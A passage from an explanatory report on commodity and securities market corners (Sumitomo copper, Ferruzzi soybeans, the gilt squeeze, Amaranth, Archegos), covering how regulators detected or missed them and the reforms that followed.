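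| Effective action | May 8, 1996, when it moved Hamanaka | None of its own before he lost his post | None of its own before he lost his post |

Sumitomo's detection lag was about eleven years. It had no response lag in the usual sense, because it removed Hamanaka four weeks before learning what he had done. For the LME and the CFTC, the detection lag was between about a year and a half and just over two years.

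In May, the LME announced that the cash and three-month prices should stay within 1 per cent of each other, or about $27 on copper at $2,700 a tonne. Sumitomo removed Hamanaka the same month, so it is hard to tell whether the announcement had any effect. The CFTC might have noticed something sooner. In the Loeb ruling, the Seventh Circuit said Sumitomo held about 10 per cent of all long copper positions on Comex in June 1995, though the court had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour. Daily reports covered those positions, but not Sumitomo's much larger ones in London.

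### One man or a company?

Copper fell from about $2,600 a tonne in May to $1,745 after the confession. Sumitomo's losses grew to $2.6 billion as it closed the positions, and it reported its first annual loss since 1919. Akiyama resigned in February 1997. On March 26, 1998, the Tokyo court sentenced Hamanaka to eight years in prison for fraud and forgery.

Akiyama said from the start that Hamanaka had acted alone and hidden his trades with great skill. Company officials told CNN's financial news service that he had faked the signatures of two supervisors and that the supervisors knew nothing of the trades (Dorman, 1996, *Copper-trading king jailed*). Prosecutors investigated whether managers had been involved and charged none.

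The Tokyo court accepted that Hamanaka had deceived Sumitomo but blamed the company as well. An internal investigation in the early 1990s had found that Sumitomo lacked proper control over the copper team, but the company did not fix the problem. The judge also found that Sumitomo had in effect condoned Hamanaka's speculation while officially denying that it speculated. Hamanaka's lawyers argued that he had been trying to recover the firm's losses, not enrich himself. The CFTC later mentioned signs that he might have profited personally, and Sumitomo sued him over millions of dollars.

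In May 1998 Sumitomo agreed to pay $150 million to settle the CFTC's charges, without admitting or denying them. Of this, $125 million was a penalty and $25 million was for people harmed by the manipulation. Sumitomo maintained that Hamanaka's trades were unauthorised and hidden from other officials. The CFTC made no finding on that, but held the company responsible for its trader's acts. It also found that company officials had overlooked warnings from the market and from Hamanaka's conduct. Sumitomo paid about $134 million more to settle with futures traders.

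### London's new rules

The LME's leaders blamed Sumitomo. King called the affair a failure of control at a company "on the other side of the world which is not in our jurisdiction". Bagri added that a significant part of the losses came from OTC trading financed by banks, according to The Independent's *Bagri defends role of LME*. The exchange could not inspect Sumitomo's books, but the corner used LME contracts and copper in LME-approved warehouses, both of which the exchange could regulate.

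The SIB reviewed the exchange for six months, at a cost of £750,000 to the LME, and published its report on December 19, 1996. Rodgers (1996), in *SIB warns on conflict of interest at LME*, describes a seven-point programme that left the exchange's distinctive way of trading largely intact. At times, so many LME directors had an interest in the market that a special committee had to deal with developments. The SIB had found no abuse, but it wanted the directors to hand the monitoring of trades to full-time staff and keep away from market-sensitive information. It also wanted more independent directors, a new head of market regulation and enforcement, and information sharing with the SFA. Threlkeld was unimpressed, and said the LME needed a new body "with teeth and powers to put a stop to corruption and fraud".

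In its answers to the SIB, the metals industry broadly agreed that the exchange should receive more position reports but disagreed about how much to make public. The LME promised to collect reports of large positions more often, tighten its warehouse rules and share surveillance information, according to The Northern Miner's *1996 a year metals traders would like to forget*. It also defined a new total open interest figure that excluded the clearing house's own positions, because including them would have been misleading.

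In October 1998, after a year of consultation, the LME issued guidance for dominant holders. FIA's *LME Lending Guidance* (2019) explains that a trader's share is its warrants plus its contracts for delivery in the next few days, divided by all the warrants available. A trader with a share of 50 per cent or more had to lend to anyone who asked. It could charge at most 0.5 per cent of the cash price per day, or $14 a tonne at a price of $2,800, and at most 0.25 per cent after five days.

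Unlike a position limit, the guidance lets a trader own any amount of metal. The LME's *Concentration of Warrant Holdings* (2001) describes the aim as preventing the abuse of dominant positions, not dominance itself. The rule removes much of the profit from a corner because trapped shorts can borrow metal at a capped price. Officials also need not prove why the trader bought the metal, so Hamanaka's claim that he was sifting for good copper would not have excused him from lending. But the calculation covers only warrants and contracts close to delivery, so it would have missed most of his forward position in the summer of 1995. In 2022 the LME again failed to see a large position, this time a short one in nickel.

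The exchange has since extended the approach. *LME introduces new rules to limit market impact of large metal bets* (McKeigue, 2025) reported that in June 2025, with stocks low, the exchange introduced temporary rules for anyone whose position in the nearest monthly contract exceeded all the available stock of a metal. Such a trader must offer to lend the excess. LME's *Decision notice on amendment to lending rules* (2026) records broad support for making the rules permanent, although one respondent preferred a blanket position limit.

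### Would transparency have deterred Hamanaka?

In *Manipulation of Metals Futures* (1997), the economist Christopher Gilbert argued that regulators should rely more on deterrence than on prosecution. In his view, manipulating futures was not illegal under Britain's financial services rules. He proposed that traders' positions be reported to the exchange client by client, and that the exchange publish suitable totals. He found no evidence that the LME had done too little to stop manipulation, but thought regulators could demand higher standards because so many people relied on its prices.

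The case supports his doubts about prosecution. The CFTC's penalty came two and a half years after the corner and was roughly equal to the gains. A trader who expects to lose only what he gained, and only if he is caught, has little reason to stop. Hamanaka went to prison for deceiving his employer, not for manipulating the price of copper. He had also been committing fraud for years to hide his losses, so the threat of one more charge was unlikely to deter him.

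Client-by-client reports would have made the position much easier to see. The "B" account at Merrill held only about two-fifths of the nearly 2 million tonnes, and Sumitomo held much of the rest through brokers that were not members of the exchange. Sumitomo also seems to have avoided closer scrutiny where it could. Its American subsidiary stopped trading on Comex in 1993, and Spink suggests that the company's size drove it from a strictly regulated market to a looser one. That is some evidence that such rules deter, but also that they can move a position elsewhere. Even client-by-client LME reports would not have covered private contracts with banks.

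Reports would not have exposed the false hedge, however. The LME knew in 1991 and 1993 that Sumitomo's position was very large, and accepted its assurances. Merrill knew much more in November 1995 and continued to lend. Complete reports would have shown exchange officials the size and owner of the position, but officials would still have had to decide whether to believe the supply contracts, and to catch the lie they needed to ask where the copper had gone.

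Gilbert's second proposal, publishing totals, might have done more. Pirrong argues that a corner is profitable only while the accumulation stays hidden. A notice in early November that one unnamed holder owned more than 70 per cent of the warrants would have warned the shorts to close their positions or ship copper before the holding reached 93 per cent. Publishing totals would also hurt honest merchants, since rivals could trade against them, and some companies already preferred private deals because such deals kept their positions secret.

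Neither proposal was aimed at the hidden losses, which had begun years before the corner. In *Implications of trading losses by Sumitomo Corporation*, her testimony as a Federal Reserve governor, Phillips (1996) argued that regulation "cannot substitute for sound management". She noted that regulated banks had suffered similar losses, and blamed failures to record every position and to keep trading separate from record-keeping. Her explanation fits the way Hamanaka was caught. The papers that exposed him contained only information that the banks had been sending for years, and they mattered in 1996 because they reached someone other than Hamanaka.

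## Looking for a corner in prices, stocks and shipments

The inquiry that ended Hamanaka's career began with an odd copper price, before officials knew how much copper he controlled. Commodity prices, stocks and shipments are largely public, so anyone can look for signs of a corner without knowing who is buying. Whether this works depends on how early the signs appear and how often ordinary events also produce them.

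### What a corner does to prices and shipments

A corner makes a commodity scarce in one place for a few weeks. In *Detecting Manipulation in Futures Markets* (2004), Pirrong works out how this should affect prices, stocks and shipments. The contract about to expire becomes unusually expensive compared with later ones. The commodity also becomes expensive at the delivery point compared with other places and with products made from it. Shorts bring in goods from places that would not normally supply the delivery point, while owners there hold back goods they would otherwise have sent elsewhere. Once the cornerer has sold his contracts, the local price drops, few new shipments arrive and the surplus flows back out.

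Most ordinary shocks have different effects from a corner. An export boom raises soybean prices in New Orleans, Toledo and Chicago together, and it draws beans out of Chicago. Fear of a drought raises the price of the next harvest more than the price of the last one, because storing old beans for longer costs money.

Backwardation is more suspicious when stocks are large. In early July 1989 Chicago held 9.24 million bushels of soybeans, yet July futures cost 35 cents a bushel more than August futures, after adjusting for storage and interest. In six earlier years with more than 9 million bushels in store, the gap averaged 3.7 cents. Pirrong gives this comparison little weight because soybean prices had not closely followed the usual relation between stocks and prices.

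### Ferruzzi's soybeans, 1989

The buyer in 1989 was Ferruzzi, an Italian conglomerate. It had become the third-largest soybean processor in the United States by buying the Indiana company Central Soya in 1987, according to Time's *Ferruzzi's Big Pot of Beans*. From late 1988 it bought large amounts of soybean futures in Chicago and took delivery on many of them. It had a hedge exemption, so it could hold more than the federal limit of 3 million bushels.

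At the start of May 1989, Ferruzzi was long about 20 million bushels of soybeans for May delivery. By the middle of the month, it owned most of the soybeans available for delivery. The CFTC and the Chicago Board of Trade asked it to reduce its May position and explain its plans. Ferruzzi answered that it needed both the beans and the futures. It lost its hedge exemption only on the last day of trading, too late to make much difference.

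It then built a similar position for July. On June 30 it held more than 20 million bushels of July futures, about 35 per cent of the open interest, and owned about 85 per cent of the deliverable stocks. If it also owned about 85 per cent of the stocks in Chicago, everyone else had about 1.4 million bushels there. By July 11 its share of the open interest had reached 57 per cent, while the next two largest longs together held 6.5 per cent.

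Position reports identified the holder, so officials did not have to deduce any of this from prices. GAO's *Chicago Futures Market* (1990) describes how the CFTC and the exchange followed the July contract from early June, combining the reports with data on prices and deliverable supplies. Between May 25 and July 11, the CFTC asked Ferruzzi at least ten times to cut its July position voluntarily, and the exchange asked at least six times. Ferruzzi refused in a letter that the exchange received on July 10.

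The next day the exchange's directors met an hour after trading closed and ordered everyone with more than 3 million bushels of July futures to cut their holdings to 1 million by July 20, when the contract expired. The CFTC also told Ferruzzi that, for the last three days of trading, it would not count futures held against planned processing as a hedge. A CFTC official said this would have forced Ferruzzi to make a large cut in its position even without the exchange's order. Soybean futures fell 5 per cent in one day, to $6.86 a bushel.

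The detection lag was at most about half a year, from late 1988 to May 16, 1989, when the CFTC wrote to Ferruzzi. The response lag was eight weeks, which officials spent largely on requests that Ferruzzi turned down.

### The protest against the order

The Los Angeles Times' *Maverick Italian Stirs Up the Soybean Futures Market* reported that Ferruzzi denied wrongdoing and said it was only trying to meet its export commitments. On July 13, Ferruzzi unsuccessfully asked a court to stop the order. Farmers complained that the exchange had rescued the shorts and pushed down soybean prices across the Midwest.

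The exchange's directors faced the same suspicion as Comex's governors had in 1980. Six firms with ties to directors had customers who were net short, according to the Los Angeles Times' *6 on Board of Trade Tied to Firms With Big Soybean Stakes*. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee, said the public would not tolerate "self-dealing or conflict of interest". The exchange's rule excluded only directors who themselves owned or controlled July futures, and GAO found that all of those directors had stayed away from the relevant meetings. It also concluded that the decision would have been the same if the rule had excluded every director whose firm or customers held July futures.

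A farmer, Harvey Joe Sanner, sued the exchange, alleging that its directors had known their order would lower prices and benefit one director's trading firm, according to Just Food's *Chicago trade board contests soy bean corruption allegations*. In October 2002 Judge Wayne Andersen ruled for the exchange without leaving the decision to a jury. The exchange's chairman quoted Andersen as saying that its directors and staff had "acted correctly" (Neubauer, 2002, *CBOT Chairman Neubauer Letter To Members On Ferruzzi*).

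Ferruzzi paid the largest fine the exchange had ever imposed, and $21.5 million to settle a class action. It admitted nothing in either case.

### Pirrong's test

Since no court had decided whether Ferruzzi raised the price, Pirrong tried to settle the question statistically. He compared daily changes in the May futures price with changes in four related prices: September futures, November futures, cash soybeans in central Illinois, and the soybean oil and meal that a bushel yields. Using data from March to May of each year from 1982 to 1995, he estimated how the May price normally moved with the others. If the other prices implied a rise of 1 per cent and the May price rose 1.5 per cent, 0.5 per cent was unexplained. He added up these unexplained changes over several days, then did the same for the July contract.

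| Unexplained change, compared with | May contract, May 2–8 | July contract, May 23–30 | July contract, July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September futures | +4.45% | +5.58% | −4.87% |
| November futures | +4.86% | +7.25% | −5.33% |
| Central Illinois cash price | +1.90% | +2.07% | −5.50% |
| Oil and meal | +3.38% | +2.27% | −8.50% |
| All four together | +2.83% | +3.20% | −6.38% |

If the unexplained changes followed a normal distribution, a rise like the one in early May would happen by chance about three times in a billion. Extreme price moves are more common than that distribution implies, so Pirrong also compared the rise with every other five-day period in his May data and found that it was far larger than any of them. For the July contract's rise in late May, the less restrictive method gave odds of about 1 in 2,300. The largest unexplained drop in the July data came on July 20, by which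 time Ferruzzi had sold almost all its remaining futures.

Cash prices moved the same way. From June 20 to July 11, soybeans in Chicago rose 4.7 per cent relative to their average price in nine other markets. On July 20 they lost the same amount, and Chicago's one-day fall against each of the nine markets was its largest from 1988 to early 1996.

Pirrong also forecast weekly shipments from the pattern of earlier years. Chicago received 1.32 million bushels more than forecast in the last week of May, then sent out 3.09 million more than forecast over the next three weeks. Barges normally carry soybeans down the Illinois River from Chicago, but that May some warehouse operators sent soybeans upriver to the city while other barges were carrying them away. A merchant shipped soybeans west across the Great Lakes to Chicago, and shortly afterwards Ferruzzi loaded another ship and sent it east to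 Canada.

Some of the evidence is weaker. Chicago's cash price drifted down instead of collapsing after the May contract expired, perhaps because traders already expected trouble in July. Shipments were less unusual in July than in May. Pirrong attributes this to the exchange's order, which meant that shorts no longer needed so many beans. He estimates that Ferruzzi raised the May price by about 5 per cent and the July price by as much as 10 per cent.

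Ferruzzi's other explanations were that the 1988 drought had reduced stocks, so a careful processor would secure its supply, and that a dock strike in Brazil had increased demand for American beans. But a strike should have raised prices most in New Orleans, the main export port, and they rose more in Chicago. Taking delivery in Chicago was also an expensive way to get beans for export. On July 11 soybeans on the Gulf coast cost 1 cent a bushel more than July futures, while moving beans from a Chicago warehouse to the Gulf and bringing them up to export grade cost about 36.5 cents. Ferruzzi therefore paid about 35.5 cents a bushel more than it needed to.

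There were cheaper beans near Ferruzzi's own plants, and no other large processor or exporter built a comparable position. Both facts make it less likely that Ferruzzi was paying extra because it feared running out. The prices, shipments and costs are together strong evidence that Ferruzzi used its control of the market to raise the price, though no court ruled on it.

### A London squeeze that positions revealed first

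The Ferruzzi test shows how much prices can reveal about a position officials already knew about. A case in London government bonds (gilts) lets us compare when each kind of evidence appeared. For *Strategic Trading Behavior and Price Distortion in a Manipulated Market*, Merrick, Naik and Yadav obtained the trades that 17 dealers had reported to the British regulator between September 1997 and March 1998. From these they reconstructed each dealer's and customer's positions in the March 1998 gilt futures contract and in the cheapest-to-deliver bond.

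Shorts could deliver any of five bonds, but an outdated exchange formula meant that delivering the second cheapest would cost them nearly 2 per cent of its face value. Anyone who controlled the cheapest bond could therefore charge them almost that much to avoid this loss. Merrick and colleagues call the episode an attempted squeeze, though controlling the supply that shorts need is the method of a corner.

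In September 1997 two customers built a position of about £1.5 billion, 27 per cent of the bond issue. The price did not react. Several dealers handled the orders, but only one seems to have worked out what was happening and joined in. The bond began to look overpriced about 30 days later, after other traders had arranged to buy it for delivery on February 20 and sell it back around March 20. These deals, called forward repurchase agreements, gave those traders control of the bond on March 9, the last day for delivering it.

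By early November the overpricing was obvious to the whole market, and in January it reached 1 per cent of face value. On February 16 the Bank of England offered to lend the bond overnight to dealers whose suppliers had failed to deliver it. Nobody needed to use the offer, but the shorts no longer had to fear the futures exchange's heavy fines for failing to deliver, and most of the overpricing disappeared. Excluding gains from falling interest rates, the ten traders who had bet on a squeeze lost about £1.1 million in total.

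Position data would thus have warned the regulator about a month earlier than prices did, and the regulator was already receiving the reports. But a position of 27 per cent does not prove a plan, and Merrick and colleagues could not tell whether the ten had acted together. They recommend that regulators require a special flag on forward repurchase agreements that span a delivery date. Because these deals settle months later and add little interest-rate risk, regulators and a dealer's own risk managers can easily miss them.

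### Machine learning on real cases

Researchers often test detection software on invented examples of manipulation, because confirmed cases are rare. In *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, Chen and Hybinette (2026) instead used dates from two enforcement actions, neither of which concerned a corner. India's securities regulator alleged that the trading group Jane Street had moved a bank-share index to profit from options, and the US SEC accused a trader of driving up the prices of thinly traded shares and then selling.

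For the Indian case, the researchers trained a model to reproduce ordinary market data from 2022, so that it would make larger errors on unusual data. They used data from 2023 to decide how large an error should trigger an alert, then tested the model on 209 trading days in 2024. It flagged all ten days the regulator had identified and 31 others, so about 24 per cent of its alerts were correct. A version that adjusted for market volatility raised only 26 alerts but missed three of the ten days.

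The true accuracy may be higher, because the regulator had examined only the 30 most profitable days in detail and some of the 31 could be manipulation it never looked for. But its order is interim and contested, so even the ten are allegations. The two highest-scoring unlisted days coincided with India's general election results, when prices could have moved violently for ordinary reasons.

In a wider test on the American case, the model found about 97 per cent of 31 alleged days, and about 52 per cent of its alerts were correct. The improvement on the Indian result is smaller than it sounds, because alleged days made up 39 per cent of the test and flagging every day would have been right that often.

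On July 10, 2024, one of the Indian days, the index barely moved in the last hour of trading. Only the regulator's records of who had traded showed that the accused group accounted for more than 35 per cent of the volume in the related futures. Chen and Hybinette conclude that public prices can help choose which days to investigate, but regulators still need traders' identities.

### Why most alarms would be false

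Corners are much rarer than the manipulation in these tests. Suppose one contract expiry in 1,000 is cornered, and a test catches 95 per cent of corners but wrongly flags 1 per cent of other expiries. In 100,000 expiries, the test would catch 95 of the 100 corners and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900 expiries. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged expiries, about 9 per cent, would be corners.

The Indian model wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of unlisted days. If a corner detector had that error rate, fewer than one in 150 of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught every corner.

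For the same reason, Pirrong's tiny probabilities measure how rarely such price movements occur in a normal market, not the chance that Ferruzzi was innocent. He also tested a case that already looked suspicious, whereas a regulator has to watch every market all the time. If a regulator checked 50 markets every week, it would see a 1-in-2,300 rise by chance about once a year.

Knowing who holds what helps most in detecting a corner. Suppose that a regulator has 100,000 expiries to check, that in one out of 50 a single trader has claims larger than everyone else's deliverable stocks, and that every corner is among those expiries. The regulator can then apply the price test to only 2,000 of them.

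| | All expiries | Expiries with one dominant holder | The same, with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiries tested | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Honest expiries wrongly flagged | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Corners caught | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 999 | 19 | 190 |
| Alarms that are real | 9% | 83% | 33% |

The last column is probably more realistic, because a large honest hedger can also push up prices when stocks are low. To tell such a hedger from a trader running a corner, officials need to ask whether the holder has customers for the goods and could buy them for less elsewhere. A second price test adds less than it seems to, because a local shortage that triggers one test will often trigger the other.

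Pirrong again found that the expiring contract was unusually expensive in the London cocoa market in July 2010. Giberson, in *Cocoa Market Manipulation*, thought the case for manipulation was more or less obvious given this and one trader's demand for an unusually large share of the deliveries. Officials can have both kinds of evidence and do little with it. In June 1996, according to the CFTC's *Rule Enforcement Review of the Market Surveillance Program at the COMEX Division*, Comex's copper contract had a dominant long and a wide backwardation, but the responsible committee did not formally discuss the situation until the last day of trading.

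How many false alarms a regulator can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. At the 9 per cent rate it would get about one alarm for every 91 expiries, which is manageable if each leads to a phone call. John Mielke, the CFTC's surveillance director, wrote for the LBMA that such calls resolve many potential problems early. A forced sale needs much stronger evidence, because it harms an honest hedger and moves the price for everyone else.

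### Evidence that arrives after the harm

Some of the most convincing evidence against Ferruzzi appeared only after each contract had expired or the company had sold its futures. It included the July price collapse, the beans leaving Chicago in June and what the company did with its deliveries. By then, shorts had bought back contracts at inflated prices and merchants had paid to send barges the wrong way.

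The earlier evidence came in time for a regulator to act. The July contract became unusually expensive in the last week of May, seven weeks before it expired, and almost all soybean processors, including Ferruzzi's own Central Soya, stopped basing their bids on its price. A regulator watching only prices would have had good reason to ask questions then. The CFTC was already doing so, and it had data on traders' positions as well as prices.

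Pirrong, by contrast, argues that tests after the event make fewer mistakes because they use more information than officials have beforehand. He would therefore rely less on emergency orders and more on fines equal to the harm, which would discourage the next cornerer. Fines would work only if courts accept the statistics and the offender can still pay. Pirrong thinks manipulators in futures markets almost certainly can pay, but he also notes that Ferruzzi was close to bankruptcy by 1993.

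## Positions that moved out of the regulator's view, 1997–2021

The CFTC could follow Ferruzzi's soybean position because it received daily reports on the futures exchange where the company traded. By 2006, traders were buying and selling American natural gas in comparable amounts on two exchanges, but the CFTC received such reports on only one of them.

### The exemption of 2000

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 reduced the CFTC's power over markets whose traders were sophisticated or whose commodity seemed hard to manipulate. One clause, which critics called the "Enron loophole", exempted energy and metals contracts from most oversight if large firms traded them with each other on an electronic platform. Congress added it at the request of the energy company Enron and others, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural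 Gas Market* (2007).

The Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) used the exemption to offer swaps, contracts that pay the change in a price. Its natural gas swap copied the gas futures on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX). A trader who bought either the swap or the futures at $7 gained 50 cents if the NYMEX contract's final price was $7.50. Traders therefore treated the two as interchangeable, and their prices were almost identical until the last half hour before a contract expired.

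The rules for the two exchanges were very different:

| Rules in 2006 | NYMEX | ICE |
|---|---|---|
| Large-trader reports from clearing members | Yes | No |
| Limit in the last three days of trading | 1,000 contracts | None |
| Level at which the exchange reviews a position | 12,000 contracts | None |
| Duty to monitor trading for manipulation | Yes | No |
| CFTC can make a special call for data | Yes | Yes |

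Traders on ICE were still forbidden to manipulate prices, and the CFTC could have used a special call to find out what they held. ICE did not let traders use brokers, so its data identified the customer behind each trade. In that respect, its records were better than those of other exchanges.

Supporters of the exemption argued that large traders could protect themselves. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, answered that oversight was meant to protect the public, who pay gas prices that these traders help set.

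### One fund on two exchanges

Amaranth Advisors was a Connecticut hedge fund with about $8 billion. Brian Hunter ran its natural gas desk in Calgary. The fund mainly bet that gas for winter delivery would become more expensive relative to gas for summer and autumn delivery. It bought winter contracts and sold summer and autumn ones, so it could profit even when all gas prices fell, as long as winter gas fell less.

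At times Amaranth held 40 per cent of outstanding NYMEX natural gas contracts for the winter of 2006–07, and as much as 75 per cent of those for November. This was not a corner, because the fund did not control the physical gas that shorts would need for delivery and was itself heavily short in the months closest to expiry.

NYMEX noticed the position early. Amaranth exceeded its review level several times in 2005 and almost every month in 2006. Each time, staff compared its holdings with the rest of the NYMEX market, and they repeatedly raised its review level. In June 2006 they calculated that it held 46 per cent of August futures. When they included NYMEX options and swaps, its share fell to 22 per cent, and they took no action.

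They reviewed the fund again on July 24, when its positions included these:

| Delivery month | On NYMEX | On ICE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | 54,074 short | 16,879 short | 70,953 short |
| October 2006 | 24,136 long | 21,881 short | 2,255 long |
| January 2007 | 48,692 long | 25,605 long | 74,297 long |

Partial data can make a position look too small or too big. NYMEX could see only the first column of figures, so it missed about a third of Amaranth's January position. In October it saw a large long position, although Amaranth's holdings on the two exchanges almost cancelled out.

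Adding up positions in different months can also mislead. The September and January totals differ by only 3,344 contracts, so Amaranth looks as if it had almost no position. On August 9 its compliance officer told NYMEX that the fund was "almost net-flat insofar as risk". That could be true only for price changes that affected every month equally, but Amaranth had bet that prices for different months would move apart.

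### The order to cut the position

On August 8 NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its position in September futures, which was about 45 per cent of the market. The exchange was generally comfortable with about a third. The next day NYMEX found that Amaranth had moved part of the position into October futures, where it now held more than half the market, and told it to cut that position too. By August 11 Amaranth held about 29 per cent of September futures, and NYMEX was satisfied.

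Amaranth had bought back futures on NYMEX and sold swaps on ICE. Across both exchanges, it was short about 56,000 September contracts on August 21 and almost 105,000 on August 29, the day they expired. Most of them were on ICE.

Amaranth chose Shane Lee, one of its former traders, to answer questions from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. He said he understood the order to cover NYMEX contracts, not natural gas positions in general. He also thought NYMEX had limits because its futures ended in delivery of physical gas, while the swaps did not.

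Lee was probably right about the order's scope, since NYMEX had no authority over ICE. His second point is weaker, because an ICE swap paid out according to the final NYMEX price, so Amaranth still had the same interest in that price after it switched to ICE. Hunter had told another trader about ICE in April: "one thing that's nice is there are no expiration limits like Nymex clearing".

The CFTC alleged that Amaranth twice tried to exploit the link between the two markets. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 5359-07* (2007), the fund acquired more than 3,000 NYMEX futures before the closing period on an expiry day and planned to sell them during that period to lower the final price. A lower price would benefit its larger short position in swaps, most of them on ICE.

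A one-cent change in the gas price changed the value of each contract by $100. Suppose a trader holding 15,000 short swaps sells 3,000 futures and lowers the price by one cent. He loses up to $300,000 on the futures and gains $1.5 million on the swaps. An official who saw only his NYMEX trades would see him selling at a loss for no apparent reason.

Amaranth paid $7.5 million to settle the case, according to the CFTC's *Amaranth Entities Ordered to Pay a $7.5 Million Civil Fine* (2009). The charges concerned attempted manipulation on February 24 and April 26, and false statements to NYMEX about the second day. They did not cover the position Amaranth held through the summer.

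NYMEX also told Amaranth not to trade heavily in the last half hour of trading on August 29, when the September contract expired. Amaranth stopped trading on both exchanges at about 1:15 p.m. Other traders continued, mostly on ICE, and about 25 minutes later the price began to rise, which hurt Amaranth because it was short. Hunter predicted that the CFTC would investigate the price spike. Another trader pointed out that most of the trades had been swaps and wrote, "Until they monitor swaps no big deal."

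### Collapse before detection

In mid-August Amaranth's margin requirement reached $2 billion. JPMorgan Chase, which cleared its trades, became alarmed and decided on August 23 that it needed to talk to the fund's senior managers. In September winter gas became much cheaper relative to gas for other months, and Amaranth ran out of cash for margin. On September 20 it sold its energy positions to JPMorgan and the hedge fund Citadel.

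A common estimate of the loss is $6.4 billion. Lee put the real loss at just over $4 billion, apparently leaving out about $2 billion in profits that the fund had made earlier in the year and then lost. He said most of the $4 billion loss came from having to sell the portfolio in distress.

Other traders knew that somebody had an enormous position, and some knew it was Amaranth. Vincent Kaminski, a Rice University professor who had followed the market, told the subcommittee that it was like watching "a train wreck in slow motion". But according to the Senate staff, no official body combined the NYMEX and ICE figures while the fund was trading. The subcommittee's investigators did so after they began work in October 2006. The detection lag for the whole position has no end date because the fund collapsed first.

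### Did Amaranth move the price of gas?

The Senate staff concluded that Amaranth was largely responsible for the unusually wide gap between winter and summer gas prices in 2006. On July 31, Amaranth bought nearly 26,000 March contracts and sold about 24,000 April ones, and the gap between their prices jumped by 72 cents. MotherRock, a smaller fund that had bet the other way, could not meet its margin call and soon closed. A gas supplier for towns in Georgia told investigators that because it bought its winter gas in advance, its customers paid $18 million more than they would have at later market prices.

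Lee argued that Amaranth was responding to the market, not driving it, and that weather, storage and hedging by producers explained the prices. He conceded that a holding of that size could affect prices in the "extreme short term". The subcommittee's Republican staff also had doubts, suggesting that winter prices might have fallen in September because the hurricane season was ending without a major storm and forecasters expected a warm winter.

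Consultants at Compass Lexecon said the staff had relied on spurious correlations and incomplete data. Compass Lexecon's *Amaranth Advisors LLC* (2008) discloses that a law firm had hired them and that Amaranth had retained one of their colleagues as an expert. In *Did Amaranth's absolute, relative and extreme positions affect natural gas futures prices*, Marthinsen and Gai (2010) tested whether changes in the fund's positions helped to predict later changes in prices, price gaps between contract months or volatility, and found no strong evidence that they did. Their method tests for effects from one day to the next, so it could miss a price that adjusted fully on the day of the trade.

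More general research also found little harm from speculation. Brunetti and Büyükşahin (2009), in *Is Speculation Destabilizing?*, used the CFTC's data on individual traders and concluded that speculative trading reduced volatility. That finding covers speculators in general, and Amaranth was far from typical. Till (2007), in *A Review of the U.S. Senate Report on the Amaranth Debacle*, criticised the Senate staff for treating correlation as cause but accepted that the usual findings might not apply to a fund this large. In late July, Amaranth's position in gas for January delivery equalled all the gas that American households used in January.

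Amaranth's trades probably moved prices on particular days. It is plausible that they also kept winter gas too expensive all summer, but the evidence is mostly correlation and the opinions of rival traders. The Republican staff still supported closing the exemption, because the case for better data did not depend on how far Amaranth had moved prices. Lee also favoured reporting requirements, as long as they covered the whole market.

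### Closing the exemption

NYMEX first tried asking traders for the missing data. From February 2007, anyone who wanted an exemption from its position limit in the last days of a contract had to disclose large positions held elsewhere. By June, only two applicants had disclosed any. The Senate staff thought such a rule might drive traders to exchanges that did not require disclosure.

In May 2008, Congress passed a farm bill that let the CFTC decide which electronic contracts played a significant part in setting prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Reauthorization*. A platform that offered such a contract had to monitor trading in it, adopt position limits or accountability levels, and have emergency powers. The rules in the CFTC's *Significant Price Discovery Contracts on Exempt Commercial Markets* (2009) also required clearing members to report large positions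 and identify their owners on Form 102, as they already did for futures. In July 2009, the CFTC applied the new requirements to ICE's main gas swap.

This left privately negotiated swaps outside the system. The Republican staff had warned that stricter rules for electronic platforms could push traders towards private deals, which are even harder to see.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 dealt with that risk by requiring firms to report private swaps too, to data repositories, which are companies that store swap records for regulators. In 2011 the CFTC began requiring large dealers and clearing organisations to report their clients' positions in swaps linked to 46 commodity futures contracts, including natural gas. The dealers and clearing organisations convert each swap position into an equivalent number of futures so that officials can add swap and futures positions together.

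Congress gave the CFTC responsibility for most swaps and the SEC responsibility for swaps on individual companies' shares. Reporting to repositories began at the end of 2012 under the CFTC's rules, but only in November 2021 under the SEC's, eight months after Archegos collapsed.

### Archegos: one client, several banks

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang and his family. It bet on company shares rather than cornering a commodity futures market. In about a year its capital grew from around $1.5 billion to more than $35 billion, and its positions reached about $160 billion, much of it in a few companies such as the broadcaster ViacomCBS.

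Archegos built most of its exposure through swaps with banks. If a share rose, the bank paid Archegos the gain, and if it fell, Archegos paid the bank. The bank usually bought the shares to protect itself, so public filings showed the bank as the owner.

Like the Hunts' brokers in 1980, the banks risked having to sell at the same time. If four of them each held 10 per cent of a company's shares to hedge swaps with the same client, and the client failed to pay, they would together have to sell 40 per cent of the company.

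Archegos's banks knew it dealt with other banks, but not how much it held with them or how far the positions overlapped. They had to rely on what Archegos told them about this, and prosecutors later said its staff had lied. In March 2021 ViacomCBS shares fell sharply, and Archegos could not meet its margin calls. On March 25 it told its banks on a joint call that it had about $120 billion in positions and no more than $10 billion of capital left.

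Goldman Sachs sold early and lost little. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, Nomura about $2.9 billion, and Morgan Stanley and UBS about $900 million each.

A New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in July 2024. His lawyers had argued that he made genuine investments in companies he believed in. The headline of Fortune's *Billionaire hedge funder sipped a drink as he was found criminally responsible* (2024) put shareholders' losses at $100 billion. Hwang received an 18-year sentence that November and appealed.

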